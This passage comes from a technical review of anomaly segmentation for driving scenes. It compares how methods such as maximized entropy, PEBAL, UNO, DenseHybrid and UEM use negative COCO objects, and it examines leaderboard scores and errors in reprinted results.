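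where $f$ is the network, $D_{in}$ the familiar images with their labels $y$, $D_{out}$ the negatives, and $\lambda$ the weight of the second loss. For a classifier, $L_{OE}$ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output. It is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so training discourages a confident answer on a negative image, whatever the class.

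This worked well on small images. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures scraped from the web as negatives cut its FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several kinds of test outlier. The negatives did not need to resemble the test outliers. When a classifier of house numbers was trained with ordinary web photographs as negatives, its FPR95 on letters photographed in the street fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. Using 30 classes of negatives instead of 10 raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AP from 78.5% to 85.1%, but further classes added almost nothing.

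Hendrycks and colleagues also give a warning that applies to pasted objects. If the negatives differ from the familiar data in some trivial way, the network may learn only that difference. When they used noisy images as negatives, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern. Their text detectors improved when they processed the negative text to look more like the familiar text.

### From whole images to pixels

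Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, applied the same idea to each pixel. This is the maximized entropy method of the SegmentMeIfYouCan tables. With $q$ classes and predicted probabilities $f_j$, the two losses for a pixel are

$$\ell_{in}=-\log f_y(x),\qquad \ell_{out}=-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\log f_j(x'),$$

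and training minimizes $(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{in}]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{out}]$ with $\lambda=0.9$. Suppose the network gives a negative pixel 95% probability of being road and divides the rest equally among the other 18 Cityscapes classes. Then $\ell_{out}$ is about 5.58. Its minimum, reached when all 19 classes have the same probability, is $\log 19\approx 2.94$. That is also the point where the entropy, $-\sum_j f_j\log f_j$, is highest, so the entropy serves as the anomaly score at test time.

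The negatives are COCO images without any Cityscapes class. Chan and colleagues also removed images less than 480 pixels high or wide, which left 46,751. Each round of training adds 297 of them, chosen at random, to the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Training lasts four rounds, so the network sees at most 1,188 COCO images, under 3% of the pool.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these negatives look somewhat like the test objects. Their example is the dogs in the test data, which share features with the cats in COCO. But COCO also has a dog category, which their filter doesn't exclude, so their claim that the network never saw the test objects holds only for individual objects, not for categories.

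### Cutting and pasting

The maximized entropy method uses whole COCO images, so a street scene and a kitchen never appear in the same picture, and the network could separate them by camera or setting. PEBAL, the method of *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, introduced AnomalyMix, which combines material from both datasets in one image. It cuts a COCO object out along its labelled outline, transforms it, pastes it into a Cityscapes image, and labels its pixels as anomalous. The paper mentions only "transformations", but resizing is an obvious one, since many COCO objects fill much of their picture.

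The PEBAL paper argues for pasting because images labelled only with anomalies make training unstable and give the network no familiar surroundings against which to judge an object. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) reports a result consistent with this argument. It repeated the entropy training with only those COCO images in which outliers cover at least 80% of the pixels, and found little or no improvement over a network trained on inliers alone.

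It is unclear which categories PEBAL used, because the PEBAL paper gives two descriptions that can't both be literally true. It states that its COCO images contain no objects from Cityscapes or from its anomaly validation and test sets, which would rule out much of the category overlap. But it also says an experiment on the number of negatives used all 80 COCO classes, which include cars and dogs.

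PEBAL's loss differs from maximized entropy as well. It uses the free energy of a pixel, the score that cDNP adds to its distances and that is high when no class gets strong support:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp f_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is now the raw output (logit) for known class $k$, before the conversion into probabilities. Training penalizes inlier pixels with energy above −12 and negative pixels with energy below −6, in both cases by the square of the excess. An extra class lets the network abstain from choosing a known one, at a penalty equal to the energy squared. The penalty is 144 for an inlier at −12 but only 36 for a negative at −6, so abstaining is cheaper where the energy already suggests an anomaly. Two small terms encourage smooth and sparse anomaly maps. At test time, the score is the energy itself, slightly blurred.

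PEBAL trains only the last block of the network, with 1.3 million parameters, whereas maximized entropy retrains all 137 million. PEBAL therefore has to detect anomalies from features that the network learned for other purposes, while maximized entropy can use the negatives to learn new features.

Pasting removes the difference in setting but can leave artefacts, because a cut-out keeps the sharpness, colour balance and compression of its COCO photograph. Learning to detect these artefacts may help on Fishyscapes Static, but it can't explain a gain on photographs of real obstacles.

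### A separate output for the unknown

Maximizing entropy uses the class probabilities both to recognize known classes and to indicate uncertainty about everything else. An alternative is a separate outlier head, a small branch that takes the features just before the last layer and outputs the probability that each pixel is an outlier. The head learns from inlier and negative pixels with the usual two-class loss, and the class outputs can stay unchanged. Work on road scenes has used this approach for several years, and *DenseHybrid*, described below, includes such a head as one component.

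Mask transformers leave a different choice, because they already have a "no object" class for queries that match nothing. *RbA* (2022), for example, can use a limited amount of outlier data to train the network to reject negative objects for every known class. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, argue that methods of this kind confuse two situations, an empty query and a query that has found a strange object. Their method, UNO, therefore gives the classifier $K+2$ classes: the $K$ known ones, "no object", and a new class for negative objects. Each mask $i$ gets the score

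$$s_i=P_i(\text{negative})-\max_{k\le K}P_i(k),$$

and a pixel's score is the sum of $m_i(x)\,s_i$ over all masks, where $m_i(x)$ is again the mask value.

Suppose one mask covers a dog, with a probability of 0.90 for the negative class and 0.03 for the best known class. The dog's pixels score +0.87. A car whose mask has 0.95 for car and 0.01 for negative scores −0.94. A tree stump that no mask covers scores about 0. So UNO still ranks the stump above the car, even if the negatives included nothing like a stump, but it ranks the dog above both. Delić and colleagues write that negative data brings an "undesired bias" towards test outliers that look similar to it. They offer a version with synthetic negatives to reduce this bias.

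### What a classifier of inliers against negatives learns

These losses look different, but most of them have closely related solutions. The simplest case is the outlier head. Let $p_{in}(x)$ and $p_{out}(x)$ be the densities of inlier and negative pixels at a point $x$ in feature space, and let $\pi_{in}$ and $\pi_{out}$ be their shares of the training pixels. If the head assigns the point an outlier probability $c$, the point contributes

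$$-\pi_{in}\,p_{in}(x)\log(1-c)-\pi_{out}\,p_{out}(x)\log c$$

to the average loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c=\frac{\pi_{out}\,p_{out}(x)}{\pi_{in}\,p_{in}(x)+\pi_{out}\,p_{out}(x)},\qquad \log\frac{c}{1-c}=\log\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}+\log\frac{\pi_{out}}{\pi_{in}}.$$

The last term is the same for every pixel, so only the ratio of the two densities affects the ranking, and therefore AP and FPR95. In a region with neither inliers nor negatives, both terms of the loss are zero whatever the value of $c$. The network still outputs a value there, but that value depends on its architecture and the nearest training data rather than on evidence about the region.

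Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended this analysis to other losses. A classifier with an extra class for negatives learns the same quantity, since the probability of that class is $c$. Energy training does too. With PEBAL's thresholds of −12 and −6, the ideal energy of a pixel that is an inlier with probability $1-c$ is $-12+6c$, which rises steadily with $c$. (This covers only PEBAL's energy loss, not its abstention and smoothing terms.)

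The uniform-target loss behind maximized entropy leads to a mixture,

$$f_k(x)=(1-c)\,P(k\mid x,\text{inlier})+\frac{c}{K},$$

so its scores also depend on how sure the network is about the known class. Consider a pixel that is certainly an inlier but lies on a kerb, with equal probabilities of road and sidewalk. Its highest class probability is 0.50. Another pixel has a 50% chance of being an outlier but would certainly be road otherwise, and its highest class probability is 0.53. Ranking by highest probability would treat the harmless kerb as slightly more anomalous. Entropy gives the opposite and better order, 0.69 for the kerb and 2.06 for the possible outlier. The choice of score can therefore matter even when the training loss is the same.

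In experiments on small images, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that all these methods performed similarly when trained identically. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, had found in 2018 that classifiers with an extra reject class were less competitive. If the Bitterwolf result carries over to road scenes, the choice of negatives probably matters more than the choice of loss.

The same paper also connects outlier exposure to density scores. If the negatives are uniform noise, $p_{out}$ is constant, and ranking by $p_{out}/p_{in}$ is the same as ranking by $1/p_{in}$. A density score is thus equivalent to an ideal classifier of inliers against uniform noise. It depends only on how unlikely an input is under the inlier distribution, whereas training with COCO objects also raises the anomaly score of inputs that resemble those objects.

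### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a pixel has a single feature $x$. Inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and negatives follow N(4,1). There are equally many of each in training. The log ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}=-\frac{(x-4)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2}=4x-8.$$

An anomaly at 4, where the negatives are, scores +8. An anomaly at −4 is just as far from the inliers but scores −24, well below the −8 of a typical inlier at 0. This low score is correct for the classifier's training problem. Inliers are extremely rare at −4, but negatives are even rarer, so a training pixel there would almost certainly be an inlier.

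Suppose a change of road surface moves some inliers to −3. Their ratio score is −20, so the ratio does not flag them. The density score, $x^2/2$ without its constant, is 8 for both anomalies and 4.5 for the shifted inliers. It detects both anomalies, but it also rises for normal road whose surface has changed.

Real objects and roads vary, so let each of these points be the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1. If the ratio flags positive scores ($x>2$) and the density method flags scores above 2 ($x<-2$ or $x>2$), the results are as follows.

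| Group | Centre | Flagged by the ratio | Flagged by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inliers | 0 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Anomalies like the negatives | 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Anomalies on the other side | −4 | almost none | 97.7% |
| Shifted inliers | −3 | almost none | 84.1% |

If a test contains only ordinary inliers, shifted inliers and anomalies around 4, outlier exposure wins easily. But it tolerates shifts in only one direction. An inlier shifted to +3 would score +4 and cause a false alarm, because the shift makes it look more like the negatives.

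As with mask rejection, FPR95 depends on whether the method misses more than 5% of the anomalous pixels. Suppose the test has only ordinary inliers, with 4% of the anomalies around −4 and the rest around 4. The FPR95 of the ratio then stays below 5%. If the share around −4 rises to 10%, FPR95 jumps to almost 100%, while AP falls by only about a tenth. A good FPR95 therefore shows that few of the anomalous pixels in that test fall on the method's blind side, but the method may still have one.

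### Adding a density score

Since the two scores fail on different points, combining them seems a natural remedy. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, proposed the score

$$s(x)=\ln P(out\mid x)-\ln\hat p(x).$$

The first term comes from an outlier head. For the second, Grcić and colleagues reinterpret the logits of the ordinary segmentation network as an unnormalized density, $\hat p(x)=\sum_k\exp f_k(x)$. The negative logarithm of this density is the free energy that PEBAL uses. The whole score therefore adds only a small outlier head to the segmentation network, and unlike a density fitted to coarse features, it works at the full resolution of the network's outputs.

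The model trains on street scenes with pasted negatives. Its loss combines the ordinary classification loss, the outlier head's two-class loss, and a term that lowers $\hat p$ on negative pixels. Grcić and colleagues motivate this design with a toy dataset of their own. On that dataset, the outlier head alone fails if the negatives don't cover all the kinds of test anomaly, and the density alone spreads into regions where it should be low. Combining the two separates the test anomalies from the inliers.

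In the one-dimensional example the combination does not help. Let $\hat p$ be the exact inlier density, which favours the combination because the real one also depends on the negatives. At −4 the outlier head contributes −24 and the density +8, so the sum is −16, below the −8 of a typical inlier. For negative $x$ the sum is almost exactly $x^2/2+4x-8$, which has its minimum at $x=-4$, where the anomaly is. An anomaly would have to be beyond $x=-8$, twice as far out, for the density to raise its score above that of a typical inlier.

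The logarithm of the outlier probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a low enough probability outweighs any density term. Adding the probability itself would give scores of 9 at 4, 8 at −4, 4.5 at −3 and 0 at 0. This catches both anomalies but again gives the shifted inlier a high score. Grcić and colleagues mention that other ways of combining the terms may also work, and in this example the choice determines which of the two errors remains.

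A later method computes the ratio explicitly. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, start from a frozen DINOv2 encoder and train a segmentation network on top of it with Cityscapes alone. Its last layer follows GMMSeg, an earlier model that describes the features of each class by a mixture of Gaussians and so yields a density for each class. They then freeze this network as well and add a small unknown estimation module (UEM). The module passes the encoder's features through three layers and estimates two further densities, $\tilde p_{out}$ for pasted COCO objects and $\tilde p_{in}$ for inliers of any class. The score is

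$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\tilde p_{out}(x)-\log\tilde p_{in}(x)-\max_k F_k(x),$$

where $F_k$ is the log density of class $k$ in the frozen network. The module has 788,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 101 million in the segmentation network. Because only the module trains on negatives, the segmentation of known classes can't deteriorate.

Nayal and colleagues also have a version with ordinary linear layers, where $F_k$ is a logit. They drop the term that would turn it into a log probability because it doesn't affect which class has the highest value. But the term varies from pixel to pixel, so dropping it can change the ranking of pixels. In effect, this version uses the highest logit instead of the highest class probability.

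The formula counts the inlier density twice, once in the module and once in the frozen network. With exact densities, the example gives these scores, leaving out constants:

| Pixel | $x$ | Ratio | Density | DenseHybrid | UEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inlier | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Anomaly like the negatives | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Anomaly on the other side | −4 | −24 | 8 | −16 | −16 |
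| Shifted inlier | −3 | −20 | 4.5 | −15.5 | −15.5 |

UEM misses the anomaly at −4 by exactly the same amount as DenseHybrid. It may do worse in training, because a two-class loss acts on the whole score and pushes it towards the plain ratio wherever there is data. The module can then learn to cancel part of the frozen density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses this approach and combines the ratio with an estimate of its uncertainty.

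### Why real features may behave better

With one feature, an anomaly can only lie towards the negatives or directly away from them. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and two unrelated directions in such a space are usually close to perpendicular. Suppose there are two features, with inliers around (0, 0), negatives around (4, 0) and an anomaly at (0, 4). The ratio depends only on the first feature and gives the anomaly −8, the same as a typical inlier, so it still misses the anomaly, but less badly than it would miss one on the side opposite the negatives. The density adds 8, so both hybrids, DenseHybrid and UEM, score the anomaly at about 0, clearly above the inliers. Combining the scores can therefore detect an anomaly at right angles to the negatives, though not one on the opposite side.

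Delić and colleagues give some reason to expect this kind of geometry in trained networks. They point out that the weight vectors of different classes tend to be perpendicular. In their analysis, the negative-class part of UNO responds to long feature vectors that point towards the negative class, while the uncertainty part responds to short vectors that match no known class well. An unfamiliar object with a short feature vector would lie near the middle, where no class gets strong support, rather than at a point of high confidence such as −4.

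Varied negatives also help by surrounding the inliers. If half the negatives in the one-dimensional example move to −4, both anomalies score 7.3 and a typical inlier scores −8. But the shifted inlier at −3 now scores 3.3, so the ratio is no longer robust to that shift. The more completely the negatives surround the inliers, the more the ratio behaves like a density score, with the same false alarms on unfamiliar roads. COCO objects avoid this trade-off only if unusual roads lie in a direction where there are few objects.

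Training can also change the features. A network that sees thousands of different objects on roads might learn what they have in common, such as a closed outline and a surface that differs from the surrounding road. The relevant direction would then be closer to "object" than to "suitcase", and a tree stump, which shares these properties, would lie on the same side as the negatives. The house-number classifier that learned from web photographs to reject letters shows that such generalization is possible, although a clean image of a letter is much easier to reject than a distant obstacle on a road.

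An experiment by Nayal and colleagues suggests that most anomalies in at least one test set lie on the side of the negatives. On RoadAnomaly, with DINOv2 features, the inlier density alone had an AP of 64.8%, the outlier score alone 88.5%, and the ratio 92.9%. The outlier score alone could not have done so well if many of the anomalies had been far from the negatives. But RoadAnomaly and COCO both contain many animals, so the result is equally consistent with the network having learned what objects have in common or what animals look like.

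### Predictions that later evidence can test

If category overlap explains most of the lead, training on negative objects should help mainly with the types of object that COCO contains. In a same-network comparison, results should improve far more on cows and dogs than on tree stumps or sleighs. Removing all animals from the negatives should lower results on animals much more than on other objects. The advantage should also shrink on datasets whose anomalies have no counterpart in COCO.

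If the network has instead learned to ignore harmless changes, the gain should come mainly from fewer false alarms on normal pixels. The gain should be largest on the gravel, brick and wet asphalt of RoadObstacle21 and smaller on LostAndFound, where the streets look much like Cityscapes. It should also be similar for objects inside and outside COCO's categories, because the road around them is the same. Scattered leaves or loose stones may be exceptions, because they can resemble small objects, and training with negatives could then raise their scores.

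A model that learned a general sense of what an object is would also improve across categories, but it should do so on both familiar and unfamiliar roads. If it learned to detect paste artefacts instead, it should make large gains on Fishyscapes Static that do not carry over to photographs of real obstacles.

The example also implies that training with negatives will sometimes do harm, because the ratio performs much worse than the density score on an anomaly at −4. If real features contain a similar region, some types of object should score lower after the network has trained on negatives than before.

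## What the leaderboards show

In the first SegmentMeIfYouCan results, which Chan and colleagues published in 2021, maximized entropy had the highest AP on both new test sets. For each set, the table compares it with the feature density score that had the higher AP, either Mahalanobis distance or embedding density. All values are percentages.

| Test set | AP, maximized entropy | AP, better density score | Lead in points | FPR95, maximized entropy | FPR95, same density score |
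|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 85.5 | 37.5 (embedding) | 48.0 | 15.0 | 70.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 85.1 | 20.9 (Mahalanobis) | 64.2 | 0.8 | 13.1 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 77.9 | 61.7 (embedding) | 16.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 44.3 | 32.9 (Mahalanobis) | 11.4 | 37.7 | 8.7 |

The lead was very large on the two sets with unfamiliar places and road surfaces, and much smaller on the two that use LostAndFound recordings, where the streets look like Cityscapes. On the Fishyscapes images, Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 of all ten methods. Maximized entropy put more anomalous pixels near the top of its ranking there, but it ranked more than 5% of them far down among ordinary pixels. That would happen if some of the lost cargo looked nothing like its training negatives, though the scores don't show which objects it missed.

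Counts of detected regions show more clearly how the density scores failed. Embedding density responded to most of the objects, but also to a great deal of ordinary road. At the most lenient cut-off (sIoU above 0.25), it found 243 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, close to the 252 found by maximized entropy. But it raised 10,972 false alarms, about 34 per image, while maximized entropy raised 151, or roughly one for every two images. Its outlines were also worse. At a cut-off of 0.75, it found only 18 obstacles, compared with 141 for maximized entropy. The problem was milder on RoadAnomaly21, where, at the lenient cut-off, embedding density found 155 of the 262 anomalies with 1,437 false alarms, and maximized entropy found 177 with 413.

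Even in 2021, using outlier data did not guarantee a good result. The void classifier, which is listed as requiring OoD data, had an AP of 4.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Road inpainting, which is listed as not requiring it, had the highest AP there, at 83.0%, and the highest component F1, although its FPR95 was poor, at 35.7%.

### The rankings in 2025

By 2025 there were much stronger methods of both kinds. The selection below is from Shoeb and colleagues' RoadObstacle21 comparison, ordered by AP.

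| Method | Negative objects | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | yes | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 |
| UEM | yes | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.2 | 0.20 | 68.2 |
| UNO | yes | 93.2 | 0.16 | 77.7 |
| EAM | yes | 92.9 | 0.52 | 75.6 |
| LR | yes | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 87.1 | 0.24 | 50.7 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 85.1 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
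| PEBAL | yes | 5.0 | 12.68 | 5.5 |
| Embedding density | no | 0.8 | 46.38 | 2.3 |

Mask2Anomaly is a mask transformer that learns to separate the masks of known objects from those of negative objects. LR computes a likelihood ratio on features from Segment Anything (SAM), the predecessor of the SAM3 model that SAFe uses.

The top six entries all train on negative objects. The lead over the best method that doesn't is now 6 points of AP, while the lead over the better density score in 2021 was 64 points. PixOOD has a higher AP than maximized entropy, the 2021 winner, and a lower FPR95 than EAM.

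The methods rank quite differently on component F1. UEM falls from second place to thirteenth in the full comparison, behind PixOOD, while LR rises from sixth to first. Methods trained with negatives have a larger lead on this measure. LR reaches 78.4%, while the best method without negatives, the mask-based CSL, reaches 51.0%.

But that lead exists only among methods that work with masks or segments. UEM, DenseHybrid and maximized entropy score pixels individually and use negatives, and their component F1 is between 43% and 51%, no better than PixOOD's. Masks without negatives don't help much either, since CSL and the version of RbA without negatives are both at about 51%. The high values come from methods that have both, which may be because of the combination or because these methods are newer and larger.

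On LostAndFound-NoKnown, a different method leads on each measure. PixOOD has the highest AP (85.1%), UEM the lowest FPR95 (1.5%) and LR the highest component F1 (72.6%). PixOOD ranks fifth on FPR95 and ninth on component F1. LR's FPR95 is 100%, probably because it can only score areas for which SAM proposes a mask. Objects without a mask get the lowest possible score, which raises FPR95 to 100% once they make up more than 5% of the anomalous pixels.

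PixOOD ranks first by AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but that comparison does not include Mask2Anomaly, UNO or EAM, three of the six leaders on RoadObstacle21.

Sixteen methods appear in both comparisons. All five that use negatives have a higher AP on RoadObstacle21 than on LostAndFound-NoKnown, by 7 to 16 points. Of the eleven without negatives, nine have a lower AP on RoadObstacle21. Embedding density drops almost to zero, and JSRNet, which learns to reconstruct the appearance of the road, drops from 74.2% to 28.1%. The exceptions are PixOOD, which gains 4 points, and DaCUP, a successor of JSRNet with a better model of varied road surfaces, which stays at about 81%.

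This is roughly what one would expect if training on negatives taught a network to ignore harmless changes in the road. The evidence is not conclusive, because the objects change along with the roads. PixOOD shows that a method can handle the new surfaces without negatives, at least with features learned from a broad image collection.

PEBAL is the clearest evidence against a simple link between training with negatives and robustness. It trains on pasted objects, yet its AP on RoadObstacle21 is 5.0%, about a quarter of what Mahalanobis distance scored in 2021. This is possibly because PEBAL retrains only the last block of its network, which may not be able to correct features that already make gravel look unusual.

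### Newer results

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-Anomaly, a mask transformer with features aligned to text descriptions of the known classes. The model is trained on COCO negatives and reaches an AP of 95.1% and an FPR95 of 3.5% on RoadAnomaly21. On RoadObstacle21 it reaches an AP of 91.0% and an FPR95 of 0.6%, slightly behind Mask2Anomaly.

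The apparent advantage of training on negatives depends heavily on which feature density score a comparison includes. He and colleagues include only one such score, Mahalanobis distance, which has an AP of about 20% on both tracks. Readers could conclude from this that training on negatives adds more than 70 points. SAFe, which appeared six months later and trains on no negatives, has an AP above 95% on both.

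The next table sets the 2021 leads beside the most recent ones. A positive number means that the method with negatives is ahead.

| Test set | Lead in 2021 | Most recent lead | Methods in the recent comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | +48.0 | +0.4 | UNO 96.3, SAFe 95.9 |
| RoadObstacle21 | +64.2 | −0.4 | RbA 95.1, SAFe 95.5 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | +16.2 | −1.4 | LR 83.7, PixOOD 85.1 |
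| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | +11.4 | +7.8 | UNO 89.1, SAFe 81.3, both with SAM3 |

In AP, the lead has almost disappeared on three of the four sets. This is partly because SAFe uses SAM3, without which the gap on the Fishyscapes images would be 21 points.

Methods trained on outlier data still have higher component F1 on RoadAnomaly21, at least in a 2025 comparison that predates SAFe. In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) list PixOOD at 19.8%, maximized entropy at 28.7%, RbA at 46.8% and Mask2Anomaly at 48.6%. ContMAV has the highest value, 63.6%, but the comparison has no information on whether any of its entries used outlier data. The way the benchmark computes component F1 also seems to have changed since 2021, when Chan and colleagues reported 34.5% for maximized entropy on the same images,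 so values from different years are not directly comparable.

Two community sites republish results for the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Papers With Code 2's *Anomaly Detection on Fishyscapes L&F* ranks cDNP+OE, the nearest-neighbour score on a network trained with outlier exposure, first with an AP of 69.8% and plain cDNP third with 62.2%. OpenCodePapers' *anomaly-detection-on-fishyscapes-l-f* gives their FPR95 values, 7.5% for cDNP+OE and 8.9% for cDNP.

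RPL+CoroCL ranks below them. It adds a small module to a frozen segmentation network and trains the module with negatives. Its AP of 54.0% is 8 points lower than plain cDNP's, but its FPR95 is far better, at 2.3%. In 2021 the density score was better on FPR95 and worse on AP, so neither family is consistently better on either measure on these recordings. The leading entries on both sites date from 2021 and 2022, so the UNO and SAFe results above are a better guide to the current gap.

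The older RoadAnomaly set also has a mixed ranking. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly* lists RbA first at 90.3% AP. DOoD, a diffusion model that uses no negatives, follows at 89.1%, and cDNP has 85.6%. Both are ahead of Mask2Anomaly, which has 79.7%. But DOoD reaches only 64.3% on RoadObstacle21, so a high place on one set is weak evidence of how a method will do on the other.

### Errors in reprinted scores

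Most papers copy their competitors' scores from earlier papers, and mistakes spread this way. *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (Song and Lee, 2025) lists PEBAL's AP on RoadObstacle21 as 86.4% instead of 5.0%. The same row gives an average of 47.15% over five datasets, which is exactly the average with a score of 4.98%, whereas 86.4% would raise it to 63.4%. The high value is almost certainly a copying error, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that PEBAL performs well on unfamiliar roads.

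Published comparisons also mix validation and test scores. Song and Lee report an AP of 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, while Zheng and colleagues report 69.4%. Both papers report 70.6% for RPL+CoroCL, but its score on the leaderboard copy is 54.0%. Song and Lee therefore seem to compare RPL+CoroCL's validation score with the other methods' test scores, and it is unclear whether their own result of 69.7% is a validation or test score.

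SegmentMeIfYouCan scores have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues report an AP of 94.4% for maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21, 9 points above the official value, probably because they used the 30 public images. A mix-up this large could create or hide the current lead on that track.

### Why a ranking can't isolate the cause

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the leaderboards could not show how much negative objects contribute, because the entries differ in too many other ways, most obviously in their networks. Of the six leaders on RoadObstacle21 in 2025, four are mask transformers, and the other two use features from large general-purpose models, DINOv2 for UEM and SAM for LR. Shoeb and colleagues note that RbA, UNO and EAM use an encoder with about 200 million parameters and consider it impractical for a car.

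On this one test set, the AP of the methods trained with negatives ranges from 5% to 95%, a much larger spread than the 6-point gap to PixOOD. The network and training procedure evidently matter at least as much as using negatives. The first leaderboard also mixed these effects, since maximized entropy ran on a considerably better segmentation network than embedding density did.

Scores listed under the same method name can also come from different networks. Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 33.1% on RoadAnomaly21 for ODIN, which takes a network's highest class probability after slightly perturbing the image. A paper by He and colleagues reports 91.5% for ODIN on the same set. They presumably applied it to a newer network, possibly one trained on negatives. If so, readers can learn very little from the name "ODIN" about what produced the score.

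The methods also differ in how much computation they need. According to Song and Lee, DenseHybrid needs 202 billion operations per image, Mask2Anomaly 258 billion, PEBAL 1,373 billion and S2M, which uses SAM to outline anomalies, 2,259 billion. Some of the difference can come from the resolution at which a method processes the image, which matters a lot for distant obstacles. Neither AP nor the outlier-data column shows this resolution.

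Some teams use extra inlier data, meaning more street scenes with the known classes labelled. Results for NFlowJS, a 2021 method that trains on synthetic negatives from a normalizing flow, suggest that the effect could be large. Wizwand's *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS LAF* lists it with an AP of 39.4% and an FPR95 of 9%. NFlowJS-GF, which adds street scenes from Vistas and WildDash 2, has an AP of 69.4% and an FPR95 of 2.0% in the other two copies of the leaderboard. The two versions may differ in other ways, but the 30-point difference in AP is about four times the gap between cDNP with and without outlier exposure. More varied streets should help particularly with domain shift, and better handling of domain shift is also one possible explanation for the benefit of negatives.

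Additional processing steps make the methods even harder to compare. Maximized entropy's leaderboard entry includes a second model that removes likely false alarms. Shoeb and colleagues cite this model and the outlier training as reasons for the entry's high rank among uncertainty-based methods. LR, JSRNet and DaCUP explicitly use the fact that the obstacle track scores only the road, which gives them an advantage over general anomaly methods.

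The entries are also not a representative sample. Teams choose whether to submit, to which track and with which version, and they have little reason to publish a variant that scores badly. If most groups with large networks also use negatives, methods with negatives will fill the top of the table whether or not the negatives are responsible for the results. The opposite risk is that a method without negatives may win because its strongest competitors never entered, as the LostAndFound-NoKnown comparison shows by not including UNO and EAM.

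### Conflicting labels

There is no agreement on which methods count as using outlier data. SegmentMeIfYouCan's rules also let methods use such data to reduce the effects of domain shift, so a tick does not necessarily mean that a method used negative objects. The "Augmentations" column on Papers With Code 2 has a "Yes" for both cDNP+OE and NFlowJS-GF, although cDNP+OE added negative objects and NFlowJS-GF added ordinary street scenes.

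Artificial negatives cause similar confusion. Wizwand labels NFlowJS as using no auxiliary data, which is correct if only real photographs count. Shoeb and colleagues leave FlowEneDet unmarked, although it uses as negatives the inlier pixels that the segmentation network misclassified. They also describe RbA as training on objects from other photo collections, while *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that generate synthetic negatives.

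Song and Lee introduce a technique that alters the features of unknown objects. They present it as an alternative to inserting COCO objects, but their training procedure still inserts COCO objects into Cityscapes images and then applies the technique to them.

The void classifier and SynBoost both have a tick in the 2021 benchmark paper by Chan and colleagues. Wizwand labels the void classifier "false", presumably because its outliers are leftover regions of Cityscapes itself, and labels SynBoost "true". SynBoost, which reconstructs the image and combines the differences from the original with measures of uncertainty, has no mark in the 2025 comparison by Shoeb and colleagues.

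Which family is ahead can depend on whether SynBoost is classed as using outlier data. In Wizwand's list of results from December 2021, SynBoost leads on Fishyscapes Lost and Found with an AP of 43.2%. The best entry without auxiliary data is NFlowJS with 39.4%, so methods with outlier data lead by about 4 points. If SynBoost is counted as a method without outlier data, the best method that uses such data is an outlier head at 31.3%, and its family trails by about 12 points.

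## The same network with and without negative objects

Researchers can measure how much negative objects contribute by testing the same network twice, once after training on inliers alone and once after training on both inliers and negatives. The architecture, pretraining and inlier data stay fixed, so they can't explain a difference in the results.

The survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists RbA on RoadObstacle21 with and without negatives, but the two entries probably come from different networks. RbA has an AP of 87.85% and an FPR95 of 3.33% without negatives, and 95.12% and 0.08% with them, a gain of 7.3 points of AP. The *RbA* paper reports the same result without negatives but only 91.8% and 0.5% with them, a gain of 4 points of AP. Both versions in that paper use a Swin-B encoder, and their only street scenes are from Cityscapes. Shoeb and colleagues give the encoder as the larger Swin-L.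 Nayal, the first author of *RbA*, also writes with colleagues in another paper that RbA trained on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world. The 95.12% entry may therefore be a later submission with a larger encoder and more inlier data.

The next table lists the comparisons in which the encoder and the inlier data stay fixed. It gives each score in percent, before and after adding negatives.

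| Method | Encoder (pretraining) | Inlier data | Negatives | Test set | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
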